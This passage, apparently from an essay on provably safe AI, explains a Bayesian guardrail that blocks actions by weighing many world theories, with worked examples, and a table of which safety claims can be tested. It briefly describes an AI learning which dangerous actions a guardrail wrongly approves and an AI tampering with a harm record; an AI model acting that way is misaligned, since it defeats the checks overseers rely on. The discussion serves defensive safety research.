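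Narrow applications give the defenders better evidence. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by a red team on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. The attacks tested the assumptions behind the proofs, which the proofs themselves could not do. Ammann adds that the effort needed for such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the system, and that AI may change this.

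In her 2026 thesis, she also concedes that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness for models of climate, epidemics and the economy. This is useful because a proof could reveal that two parts of an epidemic model use different infection rates, but a consistent model could still have the wrong rate.

She also treats as unsolved Dickson's problem of how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it applies to the machine in front of them. A buyer cannot tell by looking whether a chip matches the design in the proof, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. So even with a severely tested model, someone has to inspect the equipment.

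### Keeping many models at once

So far, the proof has relied on one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping many, called theories, and updating the probability of each as data arrive. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm under each theory that is still plausible. It blocks the action if any of these estimates is too high.

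To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are five theories about what an action would do to the grid:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.15 | 1% |
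| D | 0.04 | 30% |
| E | 0.01 | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 2.4% probability of harm. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, so its limit is 1%. With α = 0.02, it also keeps D, which raises the limit to 30%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all five theories, and the limit is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the guardrail will keep the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the limit. If the true theory in this example had a prior of 0.2, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.01, so the guardrail would have to keep even theory E.

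The proof relies on a limit on how often Bayes factors mislead. When the true theory generates the data, there is at most a 10% chance that its posterior will ever fall to a tenth of its prior, however long the system collects data. The calculation is Bayesian, but the guarantee is an error probability, so severe testers have no reason to object to it.

This guarantee can make the guardrail overly cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, the same guarantee requires α below 0.00000005. The guardrail may then have to keep a far-fetched theory under which almost any action is dangerous.

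Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. On each turn, an AI agent chooses one of ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

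The results also show that a test averaging over dangerous and harmless actions would have made this guardrail look better than it was. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it usually *underestimated* harm for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5.

### What severe tests would add

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. This is the Bayesian catch-all problem again, and it is serious for a grid or a society, where every theory anyone has written down is probably wrong in some way. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the data as a whole. Such a theory might predict ordinary days very well and still badly underestimate a rare disaster.

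In the published game, the true theory was always on the list. For a severe test, researchers would remove it and count how often the true harm exceeded the guardrail's limit. They could repeat this with theories that were wrong to different degrees, as physicists do when they plant signals with departures of known size. They could also check whether the leading theories predict new data well, since a theory can beat the others on the list and still predict poorly.

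Testers should also plant dangerous actions and count how many the guardrail blocks. In use, however, an AI system proposes the actions, and it may have learned which dangerous ones the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the posteriors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites their work and asks whether a "Scientist AI" could offer a safer path than AI agents.

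One of their examples describes an error that no test on past data can expose. One theory is that a warning appears when harm has *occurred*, and another is that it appears when harm has been *recorded*. As long as the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so the data cannot favour either. Their predictions would differ only if the AI system tampered with the record, and by then the warning would be useless.

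Here the Bayesian method has an advantage, because it lets the guardrail act on a difference between theories that nobody has tested yet. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. Severe testing would only show that neither theory has passed a test against the other.

### Which claims can people test?

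Sorting a world model's claims by how testable they are shows where a proof would be worth having:

| Claim | Can people test it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A meter reads to within 1% | Now | Another instrument can check it |
| A battery responds within two seconds | Now | Engineers can trigger it hundreds of times |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses a list of pathogens | Now | Testers can submit them |
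| A network's error rate is low for a known set of faults | Now | Engineers can plant the faults |
| Large disturbances are rarer than one in 100 years | At great cost | It takes about 300 years of records |
| Thousands of different inverters do not disturb each other | At great cost | No laboratory can connect them all |
| The model is accurate wherever a new controller takes the grid | At great cost | Each new version needs its own tests |
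| No attacker can find another weakness | Not by known means | Attackers are not a random sample |
| No new DNA sequence that passes the screen is harmful | Not by known means | Biologists cannot recognise every harmful sequence |
| A chatbot's answers will not mislead people | Not by known means | The effect depends on who reads them and why |
| The model leaves out nothing important | Not by known means | Nobody can list what they have not thought of |

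The last row applies to every world model, including those of bridges and aircraft, where engineers manage it with safety margins, backups and long experience of similar designs. They don't have that experience with a new kind of AI controller, so it needs larger margins and tighter limits on what it may do.

With those precautions, a proof about a battery controller or a DNA screening machine seems feasible now, because it relies mostly on claims in the first group. A proof about a national grid would need several claims from the second group, and the grid's operators would have to collect evidence over years while the controller ran only a small part of the system. For an AI system that advises millions of people on any subject, the important claims are in the third group. A proof could still cover its software, but nobody knows how to test a model of its effects on the world severely enough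 to support a proof about those effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to combine strong models of its equipment with weaker ones of society. This is sensible as long as the safety claim is no broader than the tested parts can support. Designers can sometimes narrow the claim enough, for example by replacing "no harmful DNA" with "none of these pathogens", or by giving every car charger a delay that its software cannot change. Each change leaves some danger outside the proof, which people have to deal with by other means.
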